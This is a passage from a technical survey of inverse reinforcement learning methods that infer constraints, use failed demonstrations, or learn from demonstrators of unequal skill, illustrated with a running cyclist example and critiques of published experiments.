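The method identifies errors by their disagreement with the majority of the data, so most of the data has to be good. Suppose the cyclist with the false belief about gravel rides through the puddle on nine mornings out of ten. On the tenth, a friend persuades her to try the gravel, and she arrives with dry feet and undamaged tyres. The algorithm would probably treat the tenth ride as unreliable.

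## Prohibitions inferred by comparison with a known goal

An analyst often knows most of what an expert wants. For example, the analyst may know that the cyclist wants to get to work quickly, but not where she isn't allowed to ride. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start from a *nominal goal*, a reward assumed to be known, and look for the prohibitions that best explain why the expert doesn't simply pursue it. Their method compares the expert with an imaginary rider who has the same goal but no prohibitions, whereas relative entropy IRL compares her with riders who pursue none of her goals.

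Suppose a lawn lies between the cyclist and her office. The analyst calculates that a rider who cared only about speed would cut across it on 30% of rides. The cyclist never does so in ten recorded rides, perhaps because the park forbids it.

### How much a prohibition explains

Scobee and Sastry use the trajectory-level model and assume that each action has only one possible outcome. If $R$ is the nominal reward and $C$ a set of prohibitions, then

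$$P(\tau\mid C) = \begin{cases} e^{R(\tau)}/Z(C) & \text{if } \tau \text{ respects } C\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $Z(C)$ adds up $e^{R(\tau)}$ over all the permitted trajectories. A new prohibition makes $Z$ smaller, so every trajectory that is still permitted becomes more probable. If the unconstrained rider would break the new rule on a share $q$ of rides, $N$ demonstrations that all respect it become more probable by a factor of

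$$\left(\frac{1}{1-q}\right)^{N}$$

For the lawn, this is (1/0.7)¹⁰, or about 35. The best prohibition is therefore the one that the unconstrained rider would break most often, among those that no demonstration breaks.

The analyst has to restrict the candidate prohibitions, because otherwise the best explanation would forbid everything the expert didn't do. Scobee and Sastry's candidates each forbid one state, one action or one feature. The program calculates the share of trajectories that would break each one. It adds the candidate with the largest share, then recalculates, because a rider who has to keep off the lawn may be more likely to cross a flower bed. This greedy search can miss the best combination, but its prohibitions rule out at least 63% as much of the unconstrained behaviour as the best set of the same size would.

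The search stops when the next prohibition would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold. The improvement is the fall in Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recordings and the model, which equals $\ln\frac{1}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the share of rides on which the modelled rider would break the new rule. The main tests use a threshold of 0.1, so the program leaves out any rule that the modelled rider would break on less than about 9.5% of rides, however many demonstrations there are.

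### One accident in ten rides

If the cyclist skids onto the lawn once, a ban on the lawn gives that ride a probability of zero, and therefore all ten rides together, even though she stayed off the lawn in the other nine. The program can no longer learn the general rule, but it may still forbid the squares of grass she didn't touch if it treats each square as a separate state.

Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they hope that future work will remove the need to isolate the successful demonstrations first. The treatment of random outcomes they suggest in an appendix also assumes that someone has already excluded the trajectories in which chance led to a violation.

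More recordings make the program less likely to forbid harmless places, but more likely to miss the prohibition on the lawn. If the cyclist would visit a harmless place on 10% of rides, there is a 35% chance that ten recordings don't include it, and the program would then forbid it. With 100 recordings, that chance is negligible. But if she skids onto the forbidden lawn on 2% of rides, the chance that the recordings include such an accident rises from 18% with ten recordings to 87% with 100.

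In the published tests, the demonstrators respected the constraints. One test used a nine-by-nine grid and 100 simulated demonstrations of an agent taking the shortest permitted route to a goal. The program found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely do anyway. False prohibitions became more common with fewer demonstrations and with lower thresholds.

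In the other test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The nominal reward came from ordinary maximum entropy IRL, applied to recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The program detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly forbade three others.

An inferred prohibition may also reflect a physical limit rather than a rule. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. The recordings alone don't show which limit is a rule, so a machine that learns from them might keep to 4 m/s² even with a stronger engine.

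### Forbidding a risk instead of an outcome

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) replaces the trajectory-level model with maximum causal entropy. Its prohibitions rule out any action whose chance of leading to a state $x$ at the next step is greater than a limit $\psi(x)$, rather than forbidding $x$ outright. An expert who takes a permitted action and reaches $x$ by bad luck has therefore not violated a prohibition.

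To score a prohibition, the program works backwards through time and calculates how much of the expert's modelled behaviour would survive it:

$$F_t(x) = \sum_{a\ \text{permitted}} P_0(a\mid x)\, \exp\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln F_{t+1}(x')\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $P_0$ is the policy before the new prohibition. The demonstrations become more probable by a factor of $1/F_0$ at the starting state, so the program chooses the prohibition with the smallest $F_0$.

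On the icy paths, 10% of rides on the right path and 30% of rides on the left path end in the water. Suppose the nominal goal is only to reach the office and the paths are equally long, so an unconstrained rider chooses each half the time. A cyclist who goes right on ten rides has accepted a 10% risk each time. The method sets the limit at 10%, which forbids the left path and makes her ten choices 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. The result is the same even if she ended up in the water on one of those rides, whereas in the 2019 method a single such ride would rule out a ban on water.

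The method estimates the expert's risk tolerance from the riskiest recorded action, but it always sets the limit high enough to leave at least one permitted action in every state. If the cyclist sneezes and takes the left path once in 1,000 rides, the limit rises to 30% and nothing is forbidden. So the method protects against slips but not against action noise. It also needs the recorded actions and the correct transition model, because a wrong estimate of the ice would produce a wrong estimate of the risk she accepted.

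McPherson and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where 10% of moves went in a random wrong direction. The first five prohibitions it found were correct. The sixth was wrong and lay on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, and the method missed real prohibitions beyond that edge. The experiment fixed every limit at 25%, so it didn't test how well the method estimates risk tolerance. In that grid, an agent that steers towards a neighbouring square reaches it 90% of the time, and one that steers elsewhere reaches it about 1.4% of the time, so almost any limit between those figures would have forbidden the same moves.

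### Prohibitions learned by a neural network

A program can't check every state of a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of candidate prohibitions with a neural network that gives each state and action a score $\zeta$ between 0, for forbidden, and 1, for allowed. In each round of training, an agent in a simulator learns to maximise the nominal reward under the current scores. The network is then updated to raise the scores of what the expert did and lower those of what the agent did, with an extra term that penalises forbidding more than necessary. The method requires a simulator but not the transition probabilities.

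In one test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track and earned a reward on certain tiles. Without constraints, it stepped back and forth on a single tile. After learning from demonstrations, it drove around the track. Two simulated robots with up to 113 state dimensions also learned to keep out of a forbidden area. The prohibition learned from one of them worked for a different robot and for a copy with two disabled legs. A competing method did equally well on the original robots but failed on the new ones because it forbade too much.

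Learned constraints may not transfer between machines, though. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods recover the set of states from which a violation can no longer be avoided, rather than the constraint the expert had in mind. A driver who never hits a wall also never approaches one too fast to stop, so both situations look forbidden. In a car with weaker brakes, the learned rule would allow unsafe speeds.

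Because the network's scores never quite reach zero, one accident no longer rules out a prohibition. If the cyclist skids onto the lawn on one ride in ten, the likelihood is highest when the lawn has a score of about 0.26, where it is 3.2 times as high as with no prohibition. This is weak support compared with a factor of 35, but it still correctly favours a prohibition.

### Experts who break the rules

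*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured the effect of violations in the demonstrations. The experimenters made simulated experts take random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the hidden rule. As this share increased, the learned policies broke the rule more often and collected less reward before doing so. The method descended from Scobee and Sastry's work was the most robust, although it too became much worse at 80%. Its robustness is less impressive because, on HalfCheetah, the simulated robot shown in the main comparison, it broke the rule in 40% of test runs even when the demonstrations never did. The paper leaves the development of a method that tolerates rule-breaking experts to future research.

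One response is to ask people for more information. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have a person rank groups of demonstrations, which allows for violations of different severity.

The largest recent improvement still relies on experts who obey the rules. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, fit a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations, then use it to simulate random changes to the expert's actions. They keep the changed versions that would have earned more nominal reward. If the expert did as well as the rules allowed, each of these versions must break a rule, so the program gets examples of violations without anyone having to break a rule. In five simulated robot tasks, the resulting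 policies broke rules on 35% to 97% fewer steps than those of ICSDICE, an earlier method that used recordings of suboptimal behaviour as well to learn its constraints.

By the same reasoning, a learner infers a prohibition from a mistake. Suppose that the nominal goal is to arrive quickly with dry feet, and that a rider with this goal would take the gravel on 90% of mornings. The cyclist never does, because she wrongly believes that gravel punctures tyres. After ten mornings, a ban on gravel makes her rides ten billion times as probable as they would be without one. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) predicts that, given suboptimal demonstrations, its own method would probably learn different constraints, under which those demonstrations become optimal. A hard prohibition is also a more dangerous conclusion than a negative reward weight, because a machine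 that obeys it will stay off the gravel even when a lorry is coming.

### When the nominal goal is wrong

The method can also mistake a preference missing from the nominal goal for a prohibition. Suppose the cyclist is allowed on the lawn but finds it bumpy, so she crosses it on only 2% of rides. The analyst's nominal goal includes speed but not comfort, and under that goal she would cross on 30% of rides. Ten rides will probably contain no crossing, and the method then forbids the lawn with the same factor of 35. More recordings can correct this error, since she has an 87% chance of crossing at least once in 100 rides, and a single crossing lifts the ban. The same rule would also lift a real prohibition after a single slip.

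The reverse error, missing a real prohibition, doesn't go away with more data. Suppose the lawn is forbidden, but the analyst thinks the rider is in no hurry and would cross it on only 2% of rides even if it were allowed. Adding the ban then improves the fit by 0.02 per ride, which is below the threshold of 0.1 however many rides there are, so the ban is left off the list. A machine that uses this list and is told to hurry will ride across the grass.

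Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of an imperfect nominal reward by replacing the exact formula with a neural network trained to predict its output. The table shows the average number of violating steps per 1,000-step episode.

| Simulated robot and hidden rule | Exact reward | Learned reward | Learned reward with matched slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
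| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| HalfCheetah, forbidden area | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, speed limit | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

The learned reward increased violations in all five tasks. The method depends on how the reward changes when the robot moves slightly, and a network can get these slopes wrong even when it predicts the reward accurately. In the last column, the network also learned to match the true slopes. That brought violations back to about the original level in two tasks, but an analyst who knew the true slopes wouldn't need to learn the reward. The results vary a lot between runs, especially for the walker.

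Scobee and Sastry's experiment with the volunteers suggests a more practical safeguard. They fitted the nominal reward to people crossing the same space before the obstacle was there, so the inferred prohibitions should represent what changed afterwards. That reward depended only on distance, though, so it could capture how directly people walk but not a habit such as keeping away from walls. The safeguard also requires recordings from before the prohibition existed. When several experts share rules but want different things, a single nominal goal will be wrong for some of them. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) therefore infer the shared constraints and each expert's preferences together.

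### Care as evidence of danger

A prohibition treats every violation alike, whereas falling into a canal is much worse than riding over grass. Ordinary demonstrations reveal little about the difference, because a competent cyclist avoids both the puddle and the canal, and takes the same route whether the penalty for falling in is 20 units or 2,000. Random errors could in principle reveal the difference, but under the Boltzmann model even a swerve with a 20-unit penalty is too rare to appear in a realistic data set.

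Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, propose using the extra care that people take near danger. In their grid, which has a cliff along one side, the agent chooses a direction and a level of care $c$. It moves as intended with probability $1-2^{-c}$ and otherwise in a random direction. Each level of care adds the same penalty, $\kappa$.

A simplified calculation shows why this choice is so informative. Let $L$ be the loss from falling and $p$ the share of missteps that go over the edge, and ignore the other effects of a misstep. Raising care from $c-1$ to $c$ reduces the chance of a fall by $p\,2^{-c}$. An agent that stops at level $c$ must have found that step worth its cost and the next one not, so

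$$\frac{\kappa\,2^{c}}{p} \;\le\; L \;\le\; \frac{\kappa\,2^{c+1}}{p}$$

Each extra level of care doubles the inferred loss. If one misstep in four goes over the edge and each level of care means giving up 1 unit, level 3 implies a loss of between 32 and 64 units, and level 8 a loss of between 1,024 and 2,048.

As a baseline, Hanslope and Aitchison gave a maximum entropy method 10,000 simulated trajectories without information about care. It detected the cliff but massively underestimated the penalty for falling. With 14 levels of care, 100 trajectories from an optimal computer player were enough to infer how severe the penalty was. Ten games played by a human were also enough, although the inferred rewards varied considerably. The human was one of the authors, who knew the game well and showed more care by holding down a key for longer.

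The baseline also differed in more than the information about care, since it used a different algorithm and moves that never went wrong. With the computer player, part of the large penalty may come from the algorithm itself, which favours rewards that separate the best action from the next best by a wide margin. Hanslope and Aitchison capped rewards at 1,000 and switched off the term that would have kept them small.

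Outside a game, an analyst has to infer care from something else, such as how slowly a person moves. Speed depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Somebody who wrongly thinks that a dog bites, for example, will walk past it as carefully as past a cliff edge. But evidence of care could help the analyst interpret the accident on the lawn. If the cyclist braked before the bend and then skidded onto the grass, her braking is evidence that she was trying to stay off it. An analyst who recorded only her position would miss that evidence.

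## Robot navigation with demonstrations labelled as failures

An analyst who sees the cyclist skid onto the lawn could also ask somebody to label the ride a success or a failure. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, argue that such labels are often easy to get. People learn to drive by trial and error, so there are bad attempts as well as good ones, and anyone can tell them apart. Earlier methods filtered out failures as noise. Shiarlis and colleagues learn from both successes and failures, mainly to teach a robot to approach a person without bumping into anybody on the way.

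### Match the successes, differ from the failures

The method builds on maximum causal entropy and needs a transition model. Write $\hat\mu^S$ and $\hat\mu^F$ for the feature counts in the successes and the failures, and $\mu^S(\pi)$ and $\mu^F(\pi)$ for the counts that a policy $\pi$ produces from the same starting states as each group. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi,\theta,z}\; H(\pi) + \sum_k \theta_k z_k - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

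$$\text{subject to}\quad \mu^S_k(\pi) = \hat\mu^S_k, \qquad \mu^F_k(\pi) - \hat\mu^F_k = z_k \quad\text{for every feature } k.$$

$H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy, so without the $\theta$ terms and the second constraint this is the ordinary method. $z_k$ measures how far the policy is from the failures on feature $k$, $\theta_k$ is the weight on that difference, and a large $\lambda$ keeps $\theta$ small. Shiarlis and colleagues first considered requiring every feature count to differ from the failures' by some minimum, but the resulting optimization problem was awkward to solve.

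The solution has two sets of reward weights, and the learned reward uses their sum:

$$w^S \leftarrow w^S - \alpha\bigl(\mu^S(\pi)-\hat\mu^S\bigr), \qquad w^F = \frac{\mu^F(\pi)-\hat\mu^F}{\lambda}$$

The algorithm adjusts the success weights in small steps, as usual, but computes the failure weights directly from the current gap between the policy's behaviour and the failed demonstrations. If the policy hits people less often than the failed demonstrations do, the failure weight $w^F$ on hitting people is negative.

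The failures need weights of their own because a failed run can be right in most respects. Suppose a robot reaches its target but bumps into somebody on the way. A learner that simply did the opposite of every failure would learn to avoid the target. Here, the policy gradually learns from the successes to reach the target. The gap between policy and failures on that feature then closes, and the failure weight on it fades. The gap on collisions stays wide, so that weight keeps its influence. (Training starts with a large $\lambda$, which nearly switches the failures off, and lowers it gradually, because otherwise the policy can oscillate.)

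### How much the failures can change

These formulas also limit what can be learned from failures. On the icy paths, the cyclist gets wet on 12% of rides and the causal weight on water is −10.99. Suppose a friend supplies failures by always taking the left path and gets wet on 30% of rides. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the failure weight ends at (0.12 − 0.30)/0.1 = −1.8 and the success weight at −9.19. Their sum is −10.99, the same as without the friend's failures.

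This holds beyond the example. The success weights stop changing only when the policy matches the successes, and the policy depends only on the sum of the two sets of weights. So if the successes are enough to determine the reward weights, failures can speed up learning but can't change its result. If the successes leave some weight undetermined, failures can change the result. For instance, if no successful ride starts close enough to the canal to reach it, the weight on falling in can only be learned from a failure that started nearby.

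### A grid, a factory and a telepresence robot

In the simulated navigation test, a robot moves around a grid towards a target while an obstacle moves in a straight line. Each learner received demonstrations from five starting states, and the one that used failures also received failed runs. The experimenters generated both kinds of run from rewards they had written themselves, in three versions:

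- The successes reach the target and avoid the obstacle, while the failures seek the obstacle.
- The successes are the same, but the failures seek both the target and the obstacle.
- The successes reach the target and ignore the obstacle, while the failures seek only the obstacle.

Over 20 runs of each version, the method earned more of the successful demonstrator's reward than ordinary causal IRL did, even when the failures also reached the target. When the successful demonstrator ignored the obstacle, the learned policy hit it less often than the demonstrator did. Fewer collisions are useful, but they show that the policy wasn't matching the successful demonstrations, either because training stopped too soon or because five starting states were too few to determine all the weights.

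Shiarlis and colleagues conclude that failures help most when successes are scarce, which is plausible because a few successes leave more of the reward's weights undetermined. But the advantage of using failures remained when they raised the number of starting states for the successes from 5 to 2,000 and kept the failures at 5. They compared the methods after 60 rounds of training, so we can't tell whether the failures led to a better final reward or just faster progress towards the same one.

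The Factory problem, an older benchmark, has 512 states and 10 actions. An agent shapes, cleans, paints and joins parts, and some operations have random results. The successful demonstrations came from the best policy for the real reward, and the failed ones came from an agent whose reward penalised joining the parts. Over 15 runs, the method nearly matched the value of the demonstrator's policy and beat ordinary IRL.

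For the last test, an expert drove a real telepresence robot towards a person 47 times while avoiding another person standing or walking nearby. For safety, the 59 failures came from a simulator, where a driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Nobody knows the true reward for polite driving, so the experimenters applied ordinary IRL to each set of demonstrations and treated the two learned rewards as the true ones. They then generated new demonstrations from those rewards. In six runs, the method did substantially better than ordinary IRL on the reward learned from the expert and about the same on the one learned from the failures. No learned policy ever drove the robot, so this evidence is weaker than the phrase "real-robot data" suggests.

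In all three tests, the failures also came from somebody with the wrong goal, whereas the paper's driving example describes a person who was trying to succeed and made a mistake.

### A label covers the whole run

If the analyst labels the cyclist's own rides on the icy paths and counts every wet ride as a failure, 1,000 rides divide into the following groups.

| | Right path (safer) | Left path |
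|---|---|---|
| Dry, labelled a success | 810 | 70 |
| Wet, labelled a failure | 90 | 30 |

The demonstrator made the better choice in three quarters of the demonstrations labelled as failures and the worse choice in 8% of those labelled as successes, so the labels depend on her luck as well as her judgement.

Labels like these can also make the method fail. The successes contain no water, and no policy can match that on these paths, so the weight on water again goes to minus infinity. The grid test avoided this because its moves never went wrong. An analyst with the steering record could instead fit the steering choices made in the dry rides, which gives a weight of −12.2, reasonably close to −10.99.

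Success and failure labels do not correct for a demonstrator's false beliefs. A cyclist who wrongly believes that gravel punctures tyres will ride through a puddle to avoid it, then label the ride a success because her tyres are intact. Finer labels, such as rankings, give more information about how good a run was, but they have the same weakness if the person who supplies them shares the false belief.

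### A few bad runs and a large unsorted archive

Sometimes nobody has picked out any good runs. A company may have a huge archive of ordinary driving and a short list of trips that ended in traffic violations. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, learn from those two sources without a simulator. They look for a reward $r$ and a policy $\pi$ together:

$$\min_{\pi}\min_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{undesirable}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - H(\pi) + \psi(r)$$

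The reward should be low on the undesirable runs and high on the policy's own runs, and $\psi$ keeps the reward from growing without limit. In effect, the method moves the policy as far as possible from the undesirable behaviour.

On its own this is a poor goal, because a car that never leaves the garage is also a long way from dangerous driving. The unlabelled archive supplies what is missing. To begin with, it provides many more samples than the short list does. Two small networks estimate how common each step is in the undesirable runs compared with the archive:

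$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{\text{frequency in the undesirable runs}}{\text{frequency in the archive}}$$

As in importance sampling, weighting each step by this ratio lets the program estimate the first term of the objective from the whole archive. The final policy copies recorded steps from the archive, giving more influence to those that score well, so it is unlikely to do something that isn't recorded there.

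The archive's quality affected the results in Hoang and colleagues' experiments, although they say that in theory the ratio makes the outcome independent of it. They used Safety-Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that record points for performance and costs for unsafe events, and defined a run as undesirable if its cost exceeded a limit. The archive mixed runs from a safe policy with runs from one trained without regard to safety. The table gives results for a task in which a robot presses buttons among hazards, with a cost limit of 25. It includes SafeDICE, an earlier method for the same kind of data, as a comparison.

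| Safe to unsafe runs in the archive | SafeDICE: points | SafeDICE: cost | UNIQ: points | UNIQ: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 23.0 | 66.5 | 8.8 | 12.2 |
| 1 to 4 | 28.8 | 114.6 | 10.3 | 19.1 |
| 1 to 16 | 30.3 | 128.6 | 14.9 | 55.5 |

(The paper's main text lists the mixtures in the opposite order, but its appendix and the results themselves support this one.)

UNIQ had the lowest safety cost in all 12 Safety-Gym settings. It was also the only one of the six methods to stay within the cost limit in any setting, which it did in five. But its cost rose as safe runs became rarer in the archive, presumably because the policy had fewer of them to copy.

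On the button task, the safe policy averaged 15.6 points, while UNIQ scored only 8.8 with the archive that had the most safe runs. The undesirable runs averaged 29.5 points, so pressing buttons was probably more common in them than in the safe runs, and because each label covers a whole run, UNIQ learned to avoid some of the useful steps along with the dangerous ones. Shiarlis and colleagues' method also uses successful demonstrations, which protect against this, but UNIQ has no set labelled as successful. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that an undesirable run may contain good actions and leave extracting them to later work.

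### Failures of the reward model

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), which applies IRL to language models, uses *failure* in a different sense. Its failures are pairs of texts that the learner's own reward model ranks wrongly or barely distinguishes, rather than labelled mistakes by a demonstrator.

The experimenters trained small language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' behaviour. For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of texts, one from the original version and one from the detoxified version, and always treated the detoxified version's text as the better one. During training, the method flagged a pair when the gap between the two texts' scores fell below a threshold. It then required a wider gap on the flagged pairs and fitted an extra correction term to them.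 Another version of the method also flagged texts whose scores disagreed with known toxicity labels.

A model retrained on the recovered reward produced about 6% toxic output, compared with 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the true reward. Results for the reward itself were mixed. Its distance from the true reward was 0.628 with toxicity labels and 0.822 without them, compared with 0.709 for ordinary maximum entropy IRL. The paper's text reports the lowest error for the version without labels, which its own table contradicts. Yet that version was the best at classifying texts, so a reward can separate good texts from bad ones fairly well and still be inaccurate about how good or bad they are.

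Patel and colleagues prove that stricter demands on failures shrink the set of rewards that fit the data. Any extra constraint does this, and it helps only if the true reward stays in the set. If the detoxified model happens to write the more toxic text of a pair, the pair is labelled the wrong way round. An accurate reward model then scores the two texts in the opposite order to the label, so the method flags the pair and gives it extra influence. The robust Bayesian method of Zheng and colleagues would instead reduce the pair's influence, because it gives less weight to actions that look poor under the current reward. Which treatment is better depends on whether the surprising examples are difficult or wrong, and we can't tell which from the size of the gap. Patel and colleagues accept that their method may treat an ambiguous preference as an error.

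### Asking about what the demonstrator neglected

A robot that can't tell whether a person made a mistake can ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May, consider somebody who guides a robot arm to show it how to carry a cup of coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and pays little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. They model the demonstrations as

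$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i\,w_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Bigr)$$

where $w_i$ is the reward weight of a feature and $\beta_i$ is the attention the person paid to it. Only the product of the two affects the demonstrations. If it is near zero, the person may not care about the laptop or may not have been thinking about it.

The program finds neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the cup passes the laptop at about the same distance every time, the person was probably controlling that distance. The program sets the threshold for high variation by simulating demonstrators who do and don't attend to the feature. A language model removes features that few people would care about, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When it combines the old and new demonstrations,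 it assumes the person paid close attention to that feature only in the new ones.

This test can detect carelessness but not a habitual mistake. The cyclist rides through the puddle every morning, so her contact with water hardly varies and the program would classify it as carefully controlled. Slips cause the opposite error. On an icy path, her contact with water varies however hard she tries to stay dry, so the program would classify it as neglected unless its simulated demonstrators also slipped.

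Twelve people took part in a test with a real robot arm. Each gave three demonstrations for each of two features under three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, showed the route it would currently take, or named the feature it was unsure about. Researchers had told the participants that all the features mattered. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. They made it worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its route.

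Most of this gain seems to come from how the program used the demonstrations. Only the condition with a named feature used the assumption about attention. Without the assumption, that condition's result was −0.017, and when Merker and colleagues applied the assumption to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The request was also ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants kept well away from the laptop, while others moved closer to show a safe working distance.

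### Questions instead of further demonstrations

In an October follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) object that asking for more demonstrations returns the work to someone who has already struggled with it. Their robot instead shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better. Before the first question, it keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of movements for which the person's answer should reduce its uncertainty most, usually two that differ in a neglected feature.

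In simulation, this raised the reward by 13.0% over standard preference learning after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in any single setting was 30.8%, after four questions.

Another 12 people then answered ten questions for each of two neglected features, under four conditions. The conditions paired the new or the standard starting point with either an explanation that named the feature or no explanation. The new starting point and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, and using both improved it more. As in the May study, the researchers gave participants their goals, so the results show how well people can convey a known preference.

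The explanations can become less useful over a longer series of questions. The program assumes that a person told to think about the laptop ignores everything else, so it can't learn from the answers how to balance the laptop against the other features. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

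Questions can also reveal preferences that the cyclist's demonstrations can't. If she watches a recording of somebody riding over the gravel and arriving with dry feet and undamaged tyres, she may well prefer that route to her own. The recording has to continue until the rider reaches the office, because if it ended on the gravel, she would expect a puncture.

### What each label costs

Labelling a finished run as a success or failure takes one judgement from someone who saw how it ended. Deliberate failures take more effort because someone has to produce them, and doing so safely usually requires a simulator. UNIQ needs labels only for its undesirable runs. Five were enough in tests on two simulated walking and running robots, although the Safety-Gym tests used many more. To answer a preference question, a person has to watch two movements, and the answer, like a success label, carries at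 most one bit of information. A demonstration contains a whole series of choices but takes physical work to produce.

Merker and colleagues used workload questionnaires from their two studies to compare the effort of answering questions with that of giving targeted demonstrations. Average physical demand was 3.8 out of 100 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference wasn't significant with 12 different people in each group. Without physical demand, the scores were closer, at 20.1 for questions and 22.7 for demonstrations, so there is little sign that answering questions takes less thought.

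Neither figure accounts for the program asking about the wrong feature. In both studies with people, the researchers told the program which feature had been neglected, so nobody has yet tested whether it can identify that feature from a real person's demonstrations. In the October simulations, where it had to guess, it sometimes discarded good information about a feature the demonstrator had handled well, and then needed several answers to relearn it.

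## Demonstrators of unequal skill, none of them optimal

Labels and answers take somebody's time, but recordings of other riders may already exist, and some of those riders will be better than others. The simplest way to use the recordings is to pool them and run ordinary maximum entropy IRL. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that if everyone supplies the same number of rides, the learned policy earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward. One careful rider among nine careless ones would barely improve that average. To do better, a method has to use the differences between demonstrators.

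### One optimal rider and one mediocre rider

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one demonstrator is optimal and that the analyst knows an upper limit on how much reward each of the others loses. On the icy paths, suppose the optimal rider always goes right. Her rides show that the weight on water, $w$, is zero or negative, but not how large it is. A second rider always goes left, and her friend says that this loses her at most 2.2 units per ride. Her loss is $-0.2w$, so $w$ is between −11 and 0.

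In general, the optimal demonstrator shows which actions are best, and the others limit how much worse the remaining actions can be. A second rider who also went right would add nothing, and neither would a very loose limit. Poiani and colleagues also show that the less often the weaker demonstrators take some of their actions, the more samples an analyst may need to use the extra information.

Without the optimal rider, the second rider's limit still rules out weights below −11. But every positive weight becomes possible again, because somebody who likes water loses nothing on the left path.

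### Several imperfect riders

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without the optimal rider. Write $L_r(\pi)$ for the loss of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, meaning the best possible average reward minus what $\pi$ earns. If demonstrator $k$ has policy $\pi_k$ and a declared limit $\varepsilon_k$ on this loss, the feasible reward set becomes

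$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \bigl\{\, r : L_r(\pi_k) \le \varepsilon_k \ \text{ for every demonstrator } k \,\bigr\}$$

Because losses depend on scale, the theory also fixes the overall size of the rewards.

Suppose a route to work has two forks. At the first, the bridge is better than the towpath by $x$, and at the second, the alley is better than the high street by $y$. The true value of both $x$ and $y$ is 1. Anna takes the bridge and then the high street, while Ben takes the towpath and then the alley, so each loses 1 unit per ride. The analyst knows that neither loses more than that. Ben's rides therefore limit $x$ to at most 1, because he would lose more than 1 unit if $x$ were larger. Anna's rides limit $y$ in the same way, but they put no upper limit on $x$.

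The true reward, with $x = y = 1$, satisfies both conditions, but so does its reverse, with $x = y = -1$. Under the reversed reward, Anna and Ben each still make exactly one mistake, but at the other fork.

Another demonstrator, Cleo, always takes the bridge and takes the alley on half of her rides. Her true loss is 0.5, which the analyst uses as her limit. Under the reversed reward she would lose 1.5, which exceeds that limit, so the analyst removes the reversed reward from the set.

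Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set of remaining rewards never grows. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's limit is smaller than the largest loss that any remaining reward implies for her. For Cleo that loss is 1.5, so a limit of 1.5 would have removed nothing. A limit of 0.4 would have removed the true reward. A limit must therefore never be too small, but one that is much too large rules out little.

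### How close the set comes to the right answer

Let $\pi^*$ be the ideal policy. Kim and colleagues measure success by the most that this policy could lose under any reward left in the set:

$$\text{Gap} = \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}(D)} L_r(\pi^*)$$

If the gap is zero, the ideal policy is optimal under every remaining reward. In the example, the gap is 2 with Anna and Ben, and 1 once Cleo joins them.

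Their first recovery theorem covers demonstrators who are close to ideal. Let $d$ record how often a policy takes each action in each state. The theorem allows any weighted average of the demonstrators and states that

$$\text{Gap} \le \lVert d_{\text{average}} - d^* \rVert_1 + \varepsilon_{\text{average}}$$

This doesn't help much with Anna and Ben. Each of them goes wrong at a different fork, so averaging their behaviour gives the wrong turn half the time at both.

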